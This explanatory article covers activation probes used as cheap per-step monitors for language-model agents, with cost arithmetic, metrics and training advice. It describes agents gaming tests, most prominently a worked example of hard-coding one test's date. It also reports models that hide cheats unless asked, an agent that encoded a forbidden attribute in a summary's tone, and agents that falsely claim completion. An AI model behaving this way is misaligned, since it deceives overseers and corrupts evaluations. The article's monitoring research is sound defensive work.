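# Activation Probes as Step-by-Step Monitors for Language-Model Agents

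## What a step monitor has to judge, and what a probe reads

An activation probe is a small classifier that takes the numbers a neural network computes on the way to its output and estimates some fact about what the network is processing or about to do, such as whether a command will cause harm. Researchers first built probes to study how networks work. They now also build them as monitors, and a natural use is monitoring language-model agents, which work on a task in many rounds, issuing a command, reading the result and issuing the next. An agent can go wrong in any round. The usual way to catch this is with a judge, a separate call to a language model that reads the run so far and scores the latest round. A probe can also supply a score, using a very small fraction of the computation.

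### A run and its steps

Suppose a coding agent receives a bug report that the function `parse_date` mixes up day and month in dates written day first. A short run might go like this.

1. The agent searches the repository for `parse_date` and opens the file that contains it.
2. It rewrites the line that splits the date, so that the day comes first.
3. It runs the project's tests. Eleven pass. The twelfth has a two-digit year, "04/03/25", and fails.
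4. It adds a line to the function: if the input is exactly "04/03/25", return 4 March 2025.
5. It runs the tests again, all twelve pass, and it submits the work.

Each item is a step: the agent reads an observation (the text its last action produced), may write out some reasoning, and issues an action. The five steps make up the trajectory, or run. *Agent MechSuits* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of command-line agents, describes this process in symbols, where c_{t−1} is all the text the agent has received and produced before step t. The agent draws an action a_t from a distribution that depends on c_{t−1}, the environment returns an observation o_t, and the context grows to c_t = (c_{t−1}, a_t, o_t). Each action and its meaning therefore depend on everything before it. For example, the line added in step 4 looks like an ordinary `if` statement to anyone who has not seen step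 3.

Real runs are longer. In *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, Bouzenia and Pradel (2025) collected 120 runs of three coding agents and counted 2,822 steps, an average of about 23.5 per run. One of the agents can take at most 40 steps, and another at most 100. What counts as a step is partly the designer's choice. It is often a single turn of dialogue or a single web request, but a designer can also group several commands and score them as one step.

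A developer may want step scores while the agent is working, to halt a run or pass it to a person for review. Screening the task at the start would not help in the example, since the bug report is innocent, and a check of the final result comes after all the commands have run. Luo and colleagues describe an agent that creates an empty script and changes its permissions. Neither action looks bad, but if a later step writes a harmful payload into the script, both turn out to be part of an attack.

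Step scores can also be used as rewards in training. Reinforcement learning (RL) makes rewarded actions more likely. Ordinary RL credits an action with all the later rewards in the run, so it can reinforce an early step that is useful only because it helps a later cheat earn reward. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this in a two-step coding task. A Gemini 1.5 Flash model first wrote test cases, which a language model graded for correctness, and then wrote code, which earned reward for each of those tests it passed. Under ordinary RL, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, then code that passed them without solving the problem. The paper's alternative, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), credits each step only with r = r^I + r^A. The term r^I is the immediate reward from the environment, and r^A is an overseer's estimate of how much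 the action improves the prospects of the task, made without seeing what follows. Writing trivial tests then earns no credit for the code that later passes them. With the same graders, the MONA-trained model scored lower on its own tests and higher on a held-out set of good ones. Because later rewards don't count towards earlier steps, only the approval term can reflect an action's future effects, so every step needs its own judgement.

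### Three questions about one step

"Score this step" can mean at least three things, and step 4, the special case for "04/03/25", shows how far apart they are.

A monitor can judge whether the step has a given property now, such as being risky or being a cheat. Step 4 is a cheat because it satisfies the test but leaves every other date with a two-digit year broken. For some kinds of task, a program can determine this without a judge. ImpossibleBench is a set of coding tasks with tests altered to contradict the specification, so no honest solution can pass. On these tasks, *EPISTEME* (2026) distinguishes an agent that tampers with the test file from one that tailors its code to the faulty test, and a program can check for traces of both. *Truthgate* (2026) ran three Claude 5.5 models on tasks of this kind and found that every unprompted cheat was a special case written into the solution,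 much like step 4. The models admitted every one when asked but almost none unasked, so a monitor that relied on the agent's closing message would have missed nearly all of them. On ordinary tasks, where an honest pass is possible, somebody has to decide case by case whether the agent passed honestly.

The label must also specify whether it refers to the current step or the next one. Luo and colleagues distinguish between "this step is harmful" and "the next step will be harmful", and the two labels may differ for the step that creates the empty script.

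The second question is how likely the run is to succeed from here. The value of a step is the expected final reward if the current agent continues from that point. It can be measured by restarting the run there many times and counting the successes. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) trained a value probe to predict success rates measured this way. For step 4, the value depends on which tests determine the reward. If the reward is based on the twelve visible tests, the value jumps to nearly 1, because the cheat works. If it is based on a hidden test with another two-digit year, the value stays low unless the agent later repairs the function properly.

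This problem already affects real measurements. In June 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had run in the same agent set-up. METR's main measure is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating runs as failures and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. A probe trained to predict success would learn something quite different depending on how those runs were labelled.

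A step's value also depends on the agent that takes it. Step 2, the honest edit, may be exactly what an expert would have done, but its value is still low if this agent seldom finishes such tasks.

The last thing to judge is whether the overseer would approve of the step. An overseer should score step 4 low, because a special case for one date doesn't help the person who filed the bug, and should score step 2 high. The overseer can give both scores without waiting for the test results. Like value, approval depends on a step's future benefits, but only on those the overseer can foresee and endorse. Value includes any reward the agent will actually collect, even by cheating.

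Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of constructing approval by how much they depend on outcomes. At the safe end, the overseer predicts how it would finish the task itself and judges whether the action helps. At the other end, the overseer continues the run to completion and uses the final reward as approval. Approval is then the same as value, so MONA reduces to ordinary RL. They tested an intermediate version on loan applications. The agent first summarised an application, with instructions to omit the applicant's nationality, and then decided on the loan from the summary alone. When approval came from having a frozen model make the decision and scoring the result, the agent learned to encode nationality in the tone of the summary. A probe trained on final outcomes is therefore a poor source of approval in MONA's sense, even if it predicts those outcomes well.

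Approval has its own weaknesses. MONA removes only the incentive for cheats that need several steps, and the cheat in step 4 needs just one. David Lindner, one of the paper's lead authors, told Filan (2025) in a podcast interview that the trained models did sometimes write a special case for each test input, and that a penalty on long code limited this. He defends MONA by arguing that the set-up steps of a longer scheme usually look odd, so an overseer who has no idea what the scheme is will still score them below a plain attempt at the task. That seems right for an agent that is not specifically trying to look good to the overseer, but it is less clear for one that has become skilled at doing so. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for present systems, partly because it gives up good strategies that the overseer cannot follow.

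Approval is also expensive if a person or a large model supplies it, so a learned substitute is attractive. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested one in the smallest of the MONA environments, a grid world in which the agent can block a camera and collect its reward twice. In the released data from the original experiments, the reward hacking rate was 91.5% under ordinary RL and zero under MONA with exact approval. When a learned classifier replaced exact approval, Heath's best run also had no hacking, but the agent did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under exact approval. Heath's runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps, while the original used about a million, so short training may account for most of that gap.

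### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for every token, using the previous layer's lists for that token and the tokens before it. An activation is the list for one token at one layer, and its length depends on the model. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) tested probes on a 40-layer agent, using activations of 2,048 numbers each from layers 10, 20, 30 and 40.

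Since each activation draws on all the earlier tokens, the activation at the last token of a step can carry information about the whole run so far, including the failed test in step 3. The agent already computes this activation to produce the next token, so the monitor only needs access to it. The model's developer has that access, but a customer who receives only text does not.

The token a probe reads determines what the monitor can still prevent. Luo and colleagues read the last token of the context before the agent writes its next action, so the score is available in time to block that action. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) reads the final token of each completed step, which suits a study that examines failed runs to find the step that caused each failure.

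### The linear probe

The simplest probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results with a constant, and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

p = sigmoid(w·a + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here a is the activation, w a list of weights of the same length, and b the constant. Suppose activations had three numbers instead of thousands, with w = (0.8, −0.5, 0.3), a = (1.2, 0.4, −1.0) and b = −0.1. Then

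w·a = 0.8 × 1.2 + (−0.5) × 0.4 + 0.3 × (−1.0) = 0.96 − 0.20 − 0.30 = 0.46,

and adding b gives 0.36. The sigmoid of 0.36 is about 0.59. If the probe's job is to detect cheating, 0.59 is its score for the step, a little on the "cheat" side of the middle. Whether 59% of the steps with that score really are cheats is a separate matter that only a check against data can answer.

Geometrically, w is a direction in activation space, and the probe measures how far an activation lies along it. The blog Astral Codex Ten explains the idea with a three-neuron model, whose average activation on texts about cats defines a "cat direction". It also raises the concern that a concept may lie along several directions (cats in biology, cats as pets) and the examples may cover only one.

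Training on labelled examples adjusts w and b until p is high for activations labelled 1 and low for those labelled 0. The model itself stays fixed. Alain and Bengio (2016), who introduced the term "probe" for such classifiers in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, insisted on this separation between probe and model and compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. The labels determine which of the three questions p answers, while the formula stays the same. A probe trained on steps labelled harmful or harmless estimates a property. One trained on whether the run eventually succeeded estimates value, and one trained on an overseer's scores would estimate approval.

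Several studies replace the weighted sum with a more elaborate classifier. The argument for a linear probe is that a more flexible one may learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the model's activations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of the method, describes a test in which Hewitt and Liang gave probes random labels that could be reproduced only by memorising them. Non-linear probes tended to do well even on these labels, so their high accuracy on real labels was weak evidence about the model. Linear probes tended to show a much larger gap in accuracy between real and random labels.

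### Measuring how well a score separates steps

A monitor turns scores into decisions by flagging every step that scores above a set threshold. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of bad steps it flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless steps it flags.

Suppose a probe gives four cheating steps the scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.35, and five honest steps the scores 0.7, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A threshold of 0.5 catches three of the four cheating steps and flags one of the five honest steps, so the true positive rate (TPR) is 75% and the false positive rate (FPR) is 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 lowers the FPR to zero and the TPR to 50%. Lowering it to 0.32 catches every cheating step but raises the FPR to 40%.

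The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen bad step scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so it summarizes the ranking without requiring a threshold. The example has four cheating steps and five honest ones, which make 20 pairs. The cheating steps at 0.9 and 0.8 each outscore all five honest steps, the one at 0.6 outscores four, and the one at 0.35 outscores three. That makes 17 pairs out of 20, an AUROC of 0.85. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.0.

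A monitor with a high AUROC can still be weak in use, because AUROC covers all thresholds and the practical ones often lie at one end of the range. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes on layer 31 of the 80-layer model Llama-3.3-70B to recognise conversations in which a bad answer could do serious harm. The probe design they chose had an average AUROC above 0.95 on their development data. But at an FPR of 1%, their best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor they tested.

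An FPR of 1% per step may not be low for an agent monitor. In a harmless run of 24 steps, such a monitor raises at least one false alarm about 21% of the time if its errors are independent from step to step. They probably are not, since neighbouring steps share most of their context, so the false alarms would be concentrated in fewer runs.

### What a successful probe shows

If a linear probe scores well on steps it was not trained on, the activations contain information that correlates with the label, in a form that a weighted sum can extract. Alain and Bengio illustrate why the form matters by contrasting a photograph of a lion with the same file printed as hexadecimal code. Both contain the same information, but a person can see the lion only in the photograph. They found that probes on deeper layers of a 50-layer image classifier made steadily fewer errors, although no layer can add information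 about the picture that the layer below lacked.

A probe's good score does not show that the model uses the information. Belinkov treats this as the main limitation of probing, because researchers train the probe separately from the model and its accuracy shows only a correlation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that an activation can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later computation uses. A probe can also score well when the model has learned nothing about the property. When Alain and Bengio attached probes to an untrained network, the probes still classified handwritten digits with an error of about 2%. To show that the model uses the information, a researcher has to change the activation and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

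If a monitor's scores are right, it doesn't need proof that the agent's later layers use the same values the probe reads. It matters more whether the probe has found the property itself or something that merely accompanied it in the training examples. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) trained probes to predict, just before an agent committed to a choice, whether it would ask the user for clarification or act. The probes reached an AUROC of about 1.0. On one of the model families, a plain classifier given only word counts and a few simple features of the prompt reached 0.93 to 0.99, so most of what the probe could predict there was already available in the text.

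## What judging every step costs, and what a probe saves

To score step 40 of a run, a judge needs information about the previous 39 steps. The simplest way to provide it is to put the whole run so far into the judge's prompt each time, so the judge processes the early steps dozens of times.

### The judge's bill

Suppose a run has T steps and each step adds L tokens, counting the agent's reasoning, its command and the command's output. The judge's prompt at step t contains tL tokens, so over the whole run the judge reads

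L + 2L + ... + TL = L·T(T+1)/2 tokens.

If a judge rereads the run so far at every step, then for a run of T = 50 steps with L = 1,000 tokens each, it reads 1.275 million tokens in total, though the run is only 50,000 tokens long. On average, it reads each token (T+1)/2 times, or 25.5 times in this example. That average is about 12 for a run of 23.5 steps, the mean length Bouzenia and Pradel found, and about 50 for a run of 100 steps.

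The agent's own prompts grow in the same way, so a judge of the same size roughly doubles the total cost. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. It likewise estimates that a monitor as capable as the model it monitors could double the cost.

Showing the judge only the latest 30% of the run at each step would cut the 1.275 million tokens to about 380,000. But the judge could then miss a harmful step whose set-up lies further back, like the empty script that Luo and colleagues describe.

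Prompt caching saves more and hides nothing from the judge. Since a model's results for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it, the server can keep the results for the unchanged start of a prompt and process only the new tokens. The judge then processes 1,000 new tokens per step, or 50,000 in all, and the server looks up the other 1.225 million in the cache. Providers that charge by the token often charge less for the cached part. If cached tokens cost a fraction c of the normal price, the bill in full-price tokens is

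L·T + c·L·T(T−1)/2.

With c = 0.1, this gives 50,000 + 122,500 = 172,500, about a seventh of the uncached total. Most of that still comes from the term that grows with the square of the number of steps.

Caching works only if each new step is added to the end of the prompt. A prompt that opens with the latest step, or replaces old steps with a summary, no longer matches the cache. The server also has to keep the cache while the agent waits for a slow command, such as a long test suite.

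If the judge is the same model as the agent, it could reuse the agent's cache. The designer would append a question about the latest step to the agent's context, and only the question and the answer would need new computation. McKenzie and colleagues mention this option for their largest judge, which was also the model they monitored, but they did not know how the changed prompt would affect its accuracy.

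### The probe's bill

A linear probe multiplies each of the activation's D numbers by a weight and adds up the results, which takes about 2D operations. A language-model judge with N parameters uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition per token, or about 2N operations. (If the model activates only some of its parameters on each token, N should count only those.) The judge therefore needs about N/D times as much computation per token as the probe.

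Llama-3.3-70B has activations of D = 8,192 numbers. A judge with N = 8 billion parameters uses 8,000,000,000 / 8,192, or about 980,000, times as much compute per token as a probe on that model. McKenzie and colleagues report a difference of "six orders of magnitude" because their probes performed about as well as judges of 8 to 12 billion parameters. They count 2D operations per token for their preferred probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, and D for a probe that reads the average activation.

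The amount of computation a probe saves over a whole run also depends on how many times each monitor processes each token. The table shows the number of operations for the 50-step run, with a 70-billion-parameter agent that uses caching.

| What runs | Tokens processed | Operations | Compared with the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, 70 billion parameters | 50,000 | 7.0 × 10¹⁵ | 1 |
| Judge, 8 billion parameters, no caching | 1,275,000 | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ | 2.9 |
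| Judge, 8 billion parameters, with caching | 50,000 | 8.0 × 10¹⁴ | 0.11 |
| Probe on every token | 50,000 | 8.2 × 10⁸ | 1 in 8.5 million |
| Probe on the last token of each step | 50 | 8.2 × 10⁵ | 1 in 8.5 billion |

For a judge about a ninth of the agent's size, caching cuts the computation needed from almost three times the agent's to about a ninth of the agent's. A developer who finds that judging every step takes too much computation should therefore check the caching before looking for a smaller judge.

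These counts leave out attention, the part of the computation in which a model compares each token with earlier ones. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that attention takes about 262,144·S² operations for an 8-billion-parameter Llama reading S tokens, but they omit it because none of their samples was longer than 4,000 tokens. Agent runs are often much longer. At 50,000 tokens, attention adds about 80% to the cached judge's operations but nothing to a linear probe's.

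More elaborate probes need more computation. Kramár and colleagues pass every activation through a small neural network before combining the tokens, and they estimate that language-model classifiers need over 10,000 times as much computation as their probes. The larger probes probably account for part of the gap between that figure and a million. The difference hardly matters to an agent's developer, because either kind of probe needs negligible computation next to the agent itself.

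### Measured times and tokens

A probe reduces waiting time by less than it reduces the number of operations. In *MCAIR*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to detect agents that report a task as complete when it is not. The agents were three open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. The probe can run while the agent is still working, and at each step it combines activations from the first step, the last few steps and the current one.

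The probe took about 0.12 to 0.18 milliseconds to score each step, averaged over 10,000 repetitions. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, took about 1 to 3 seconds per call, or around ten thousand times as long. The comparison slightly favors the probe because the timing starts once the activation is available on the processor that does the scoring, so it excludes the time needed to capture the activation and move it off the graphics processor (GPU).

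The probe takes longer than it needs to. Before scoring, the software standardises the combined activations and compresses them to at most 256 numbers. Both operations are linear, so a developer could build them into the probe's weights in advance and get the same score from a single weighted sum.

The judges' use of tokens rose with the amount of the run they saw:

| What the judge sees | GPT-4o-mini, tokens per run | GPT-4o-mini, seconds | DeepSeek-V3.2, tokens per run | DeepSeek-V3.2, seconds |
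|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 1,160 | 1.46 | 1,160 | 0.97 |
| Final answer and last 30% of the run | 2,700 | 1.61 | 2,930 | 1.73 |
| Final answer and full run | 4,960 | 2.13 | 5,540 | 3.11 |

These figures are for one call after the run has ended. In a related experiment by Xu and colleagues, agents took about five to seven steps per run on tasks designed to be impossible. By the formula above, judging every step of such short runs without caching would take three to four times as many tokens as one call on the full run. The agents themselves used between 34,500 and 98,400 tokens per run, counting every rereading of their own history. A single judgement at the end uses few tokens by comparison, so a probe saves little when the developer needs only that judgement.

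In the same experiment, the agents took roughly 26 to 52 seconds per step, so waiting two or three seconds for the judge's verdict before each action would have slowed them by about 4% to 12%. The slowdown would be more serious for an agent that issues a command every second or two. But the delay matters only if the agent has to wait for the verdict, as it must when the monitor is meant to block harmful actions.

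What the system does with a score can affect run time far more than the scoring does. When the probe's score was above 0.5, the software prompted the agent to check its claims against what it had done. This added calls, but the average run time fell by 27% for one agent and 18% for the other because the agents gave up on the impossible tasks sooner. On tasks an agent can finish, a false alarm would add steps and might stop useful work.

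### What "near zero" leaves out

The estimates by McKenzie and colleagues exclude the costs of obtaining the activations and training the probe, which a developer has to pay.

Ordinary serving software discards activations as soon as the next layer has used them, so keeping them requires changing the software. In *interpretability infra at frontier scale*, the interpretability company Goodfire describes how it did this for Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model. Its engineers copied an inference server and added code to collect activations, keeping their changes small. The modified server could process the model in a single overnight run. Anyone who maintains such a copy has to reapply the changes whenever the original software is updated, and copying activations off the GPU takes some time on every run.

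Storage usually costs little. An activation of 8,192 numbers at two bytes each takes 16 kilobytes. Keeping one layer's activations for every token of 1,000 runs of 50,000 tokens takes about 820 gigabytes, while keeping only the last token of each step takes less than one gigabyte. McKenzie and colleagues stored 414 gigabytes of datasets and activations for less than $10 a month. Once the probe is trained, the monitor can discard each activation after scoring it.

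Moving that much data during training is a bigger problem. Kramár and colleagues found that training on long texts raised their training costs more than tenfold for similar results, because the hardware spent its time moving activations in and out of memory. They trained on short texts instead and redesigned the probe to handle long ones. A step probe that reads one token per step avoids most of this data movement.

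A probe also needs labelled examples, and these often come from the judge it is meant to replace. McKenzie and colleagues used GPT-4o to write and label their training examples. Xu and colleagues labelled by hand, but made this easier by building tasks that could not be completed, so annotators only had to check the final report for a statement to that effect. On 584 of these runs, GPT-4o-mini's labels matched the human labels 96.6% of the time. A judge may therefore be an adequate source of labels for a property this easy to define. However, the probe will learn any systematic mistakes the judge makes, and checking for them takes people's time.

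Research is an additional cost. McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes from stored activations in at most two hours on one GPU, but the whole project used about $7,000 of computing. Much of that went on failed experiments and on fine-tuning the language models they compared with the probes.

Developers have to repeat some of this work when the agent changes. A probe's weights refer to directions in one model's activation space, and a new model may represent the same information in different directions or use activations of a different length. The developer then has to collect new activations and retrain the probe. Even if the new agent is only a fine-tuned version of the old one, the probe needs to be tested again. A judge reads text, so developers can use it on the new agent without any of this work, although it may also handle some of the new agent's behaviour badly.

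### When a probe pays for itself

Let J be the judge's cost per run, E the cost of engineering and computing to build the probe, and M the number of runs that the judge labels for training. After that, the probe costs p per run, mainly for capturing activations, and the developer still sends a fraction a of runs to the judge to check the probe. The probe has paid for itself after

n = (E + M·J) / ((1 − a)·J − p) runs.

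For the judge's price, take Kimi K3, an open-weight model from 2026. The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5* gives its list price as $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, which is comparable to mid-range Western models. The other numbers are assumptions:

- A run has 50 steps of 1,000 tokens, and the judge writes 100 tokens per verdict.
- Cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal input price.
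- Engineering and computing cost $11,000, and the judge labels 1,000 runs.
- Capturing activations costs one cent per run, and the judge checks 5% of runs.

Without caching, the judge costs $3.83 for input and $0.08 for output, so J is about $3.90 and the probe breaks even after about 4,000 runs. With caching, J falls to about $0.59 and the break-even point rises to about 21,000 runs. If a judge at a tenth of K3's prices is good enough, the break-even point rises again to about 240,000 runs. A company that runs an agent a million times will save money with a probe in all three cases, but a research group with a few thousand runs probably will not.

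Most of the cost of the first probe is engineering, not labels. Because the labels come from the same judge, labelling 1,000 runs delays the break-even point by only slightly more than 1,000 runs in the first two cases. The engineering cost also makes it expensive to change agents often. A developer who replaces the agent every two months would need about 350 runs a day to recover the cost of the first probe, even with the K3 judge and caching. Later probes should be cheaper, since the changes to the serving software can stay in place.

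At the same prices, a probe's saving in dollars is modest compared with its saving in operations, because the developer still pays for the agent. If K3 is also the agent and writes 400 of the 1,000 tokens in each step, then with caching the agent costs about $0.76 per run and the judge $0.59, for a total of $1.35. Replacing the judge with a free probe would lower this total by 44%. Paying for audits and for capturing activations would reduce the saving further. So would keeping the judge for doubtful steps, although Kramár and colleagues needed only about a fiftieth of the judge's computation in such an arrangement.

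This assumes the probe's mistakes cost no more than the judge's. If the probe misses one harmful command that the judge would have caught, the damage could easily exceed $11,000.

### Retraining a few of the agent's layers

A monitor that reuses most of the agent and retrains a small part of it falls between a probe and a full judge. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues studied such monitors for Anthropic in *Cost-effective constitutional classifiers via representation re-use* (2025). McKenzie and colleagues describe that work as using linear probes and partially fine-tuned models to detect harmful requests and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

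One way to build such a monitor is to copy the agent's last few layers and fine-tune the copy to produce a score. The original layers still determine the agent's actions, so its behaviour does not change. The copy takes the activations from the layer below and processes them further, so it can learn distinctions that a weighted sum cannot express.

An agent with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers has roughly 0.9 billion parameters per layer. A copy of its last four layers has about 3.5 billion parameters and needs about 5% of the agent's computation per token. Over the 50,000-token run, the copy needs 3.5 × 10¹⁴ operations. This is less than half as many as the cached 8-billion-parameter judge needs, but over 400,000 times as many as a linear probe needs when run on every token. The copy also uses about 7 gigabytes of GPU memory and needs a separate cache for each run.

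This option makes sense when a linear probe is too inaccurate and a separate judge is too expensive. It uses what the large agent has already computed in its first 76 layers, whereas a small judge has to process the run from scratch. But it needs the same access to activations as a probe, and the developer has to retrain it when the agent changes.

### Agents whose activations are closed

Customers of closed-weight agents can still use a probe if they pass the agent's text through a second, open model and read that model's activations, but producing those activations then takes extra compute.

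Wiryadi (2026) tested this approach for code review in *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*. Five open models with 7 to 33 billion parameters read Python functions, and a linear probe on each model scored how likely each function was to contain a security flaw. Wiryadi trained the probes on four types of flaw and tested them on 147 real vulnerabilities of other types, each fixed by changing a single function. The probes scored the vulnerable version above the repaired one in 61% to 67% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

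The second model has to process every token the monitor examines, at 2N operations per token. With 8 billion parameters and caching, it needs 8 × 10¹⁴ operations for the 50,000-token run, the same number a judge of that size needs to read it. The probe's own arithmetic is still negligible, but running the second model removes the millionfold saving.

A probe also reduces computation in two smaller ways. It doesn't need a written verdict, whereas a judge that reasons at length before answering may spend more time writing than reading. The second model can stop at the layer the probe reads. For Llama-3.1-8B, Wiryadi selected layer 17 of 32, so a server built for the purpose could skip almost half the computation.

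The stronger reason to use such a probe would be that it is more accurate than the same model acting as a judge. When Wiryadi asked the five models for a written verdict, they gave the same answer for the vulnerable and the repaired function in 72% to 97% of cases. The models came closer to the probe when he let them reason first and then measured the probability they assigned to "yes", which ranked 45% to 58% of the pairs correctly. The probe still did better on every model, but the difference was statistically significant on only one of the five.

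Even a probe with a 67% win rate is not yet a working monitor. The win rate measures how well the probe ranks two versions of one function, while a monitor has to judge a single piece of code without seeing the repaired version. Wiryadi says the main step still missing before deployment is a calibrated score with a fixed threshold. Better training also cannot give the probe access to information or plans that the closed agent does not show in its output, because the probe reads a second model's activations, which reflect how that model understands the text.

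## How to train a step probe

Fitting a linear probe takes a few lines of code. Most of the decisions that affect its quality come earlier, when the developer labels the steps and chooses which activations to save. For the coding agent in the `parse_date` example, the developer would record many runs, label each step as a cheat or not, save one or more activations per step, and fit the probe's weights to predict the labels from the activations.

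### Labels

The most direct labels come from a person or a judge model that reads each step. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) used Claude 4.5 to label about 200,000 steps of written reasoning, counting each sentence as a step. One label recorded whether the sentence introduced a false or unsupported claim, and the other recorded whether the reasoning up to that point had already gone wrong. For a Llama model, the first label was positive for 39% of steps and the second for 59%. A vague labelling instruction will produce a mixture of the two. In the `parse_date` run, step 5 only reruns the tests and submits, so it isn't itself a cheat, but the run has already gone wrong by then.

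Lu and colleagues also used the correctness of the final answer to guide the labels. Knowing the outcome helps a judge find errors, but it can make a reasonable step look bad when the run later fails for another reason. If the label is meant to measure approval, the judge should see nothing that comes after the step.

Filtering makes labels cleaner but removes hard cases. McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the stakes of each example from 1 to 10, then dropped everything rated 4 to 7 and everything with a confidence below 8. They filtered their test data in the same way. A monitor in use will also have to classify borderline cases, so it will probably be less accurate than it was on the filtered test data.

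How much harm a judge's mistakes do to a probe trained on its labels depends on whether they are random. Suppose the judge catches 80% of cheating steps and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones, whatever the step looks like. If steps with a given activation are cheats with probability p, the judge flags them with probability

0.8p + 0.05(1 − p) = 0.05 + 0.75p,

and the probe learns to predict this number. The scores are squeezed into the range from 0.05 to 0.80, but a higher p still means a higher score, so the ranking survives. Systematic mistakes do more damage. If the judge passes every special case that carries a comment such as "legacy format", the probe learns to pass them as well. A test against the same judge's labels would count those passes as correct, so the developer needs some labels from another source, such as people, to find the problem.

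The easiest way to label steps is to give each one the outcome of its run. This works poorly for a property like cheating, because if only one step in a 24-step run involves cheating, the other 23 are labeled wrong. For value, the probability that the agent will succeed from a given step, the labels are noisy but right on average. If the agent succeeds 70% of the time from a certain point, that point is labeled 1 in 70% of runs and 0 in the rest. But all 24 labels from one run repeat the same outcome, so 100 such runs provide only 100 independent outcomes, not 2,400.

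Outcomes also depend heavily on the task. The probe data in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* come from two agents that each attempted 500 tasks ten times. All ten attempts ended the same way on 59% of the tasks for one agent and 65% for the other. On those tasks, a probe that only recognised the task would match every label.

Running the agent several times from the same step gives a better estimate of that step's value. If the true value is V, the share of successes over K restarts has a standard error of √(V(1 − V)/K), or about 0.16 for V = 0.5 and K = 10. Ten continuations from every step of a 50-step run, each lasting until step 50, add 10 × (49 + 48 + ... + 1) = 12,250 steps, equal to 245 more full runs. Labelling only steps 10, 20, 30 and 40 reduces this to 20 runs. For each restart, the developer also has to restore the agent's files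 and processes exactly as they were at that step. Temporal-difference training avoids the restarts by using the probe's own score at the next step as part of the label.

Continuations don't correct a faulty reward, such as tests that the special case in step 4 passes.

The training examples should come from the agent's own runs where possible. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) trained probes on seven reasoning models to predict whether a model's answer would be harmful. They compared training on the model's own reasoning, labelled by its eventual answer, with an easier substitute that inserts already labelled texts into a fixed question about harmfulness. They conclude that the substitute is nearly as good. With their preferred probe design, that holds for five models, where the substitute lowered AUROC by 0.2 to 2.6 percentage points, but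 it lowered AUROC by 10 and 12 points for the two Gemma models.

Synthetic examples are still useful when real ones are scarce. McKenzie and colleagues found that adding as few as 32 labelled samples from the intended setting to their synthetic data improved their probes. Even with 256 such samples, training on both kinds of data worked better than using the real samples alone.

Cheating steps are rare in ordinary work, so a developer may collect them from deliberately impossible tasks. Some of the honest steps then have to come from the same tasks. Otherwise the probe can separate the two classes by detecting impossible tasks rather than cheating.

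### Where to read

After the agent finishes, the developer can collect activations by running the recorded text through the model again. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), a study of tool-calling errors in 18 models, generated responses with vLLM, a fast inference server that at the time exposed only the last layer. It then ran the recorded prompts and responses through a slower implementation and saved the final token's activation at every fifth layer. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) also replays finished text in a single pass and notes that this gives the same activations as the original generation.

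The replayed tokens must match the original ones exactly, including the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the markers between turns. If the agent's software shortened or summarised the history during the run, the developer can't use one pass over the full history and has to rebuild the context the agent had at each step.

A middle layer is a reasonable first choice for the probe. McKenzie and colleagues compared layers by cross-validation, training the probe on four fifths of the data and scoring it on the rest, five times over. Accuracy rose up to layer 30 of 80 and then declined slowly. In *Agent Safety from Within*, Jiao and Anderson (2026) trained probes to recognise unsafe agent runs by passing the text of each run through a separate model. On the 36-layer Qwen3-4B, their macro-F1 score peaked at 80.9 at layer 22 and was still 79.0 at the last layer. Macro-F1 accounts for both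 missed cases and false alarms, and averages over the safe and unsafe classes. Kramár and colleagues used the layer halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash. Testing every fifth layer would probably find one within about a point of the best.

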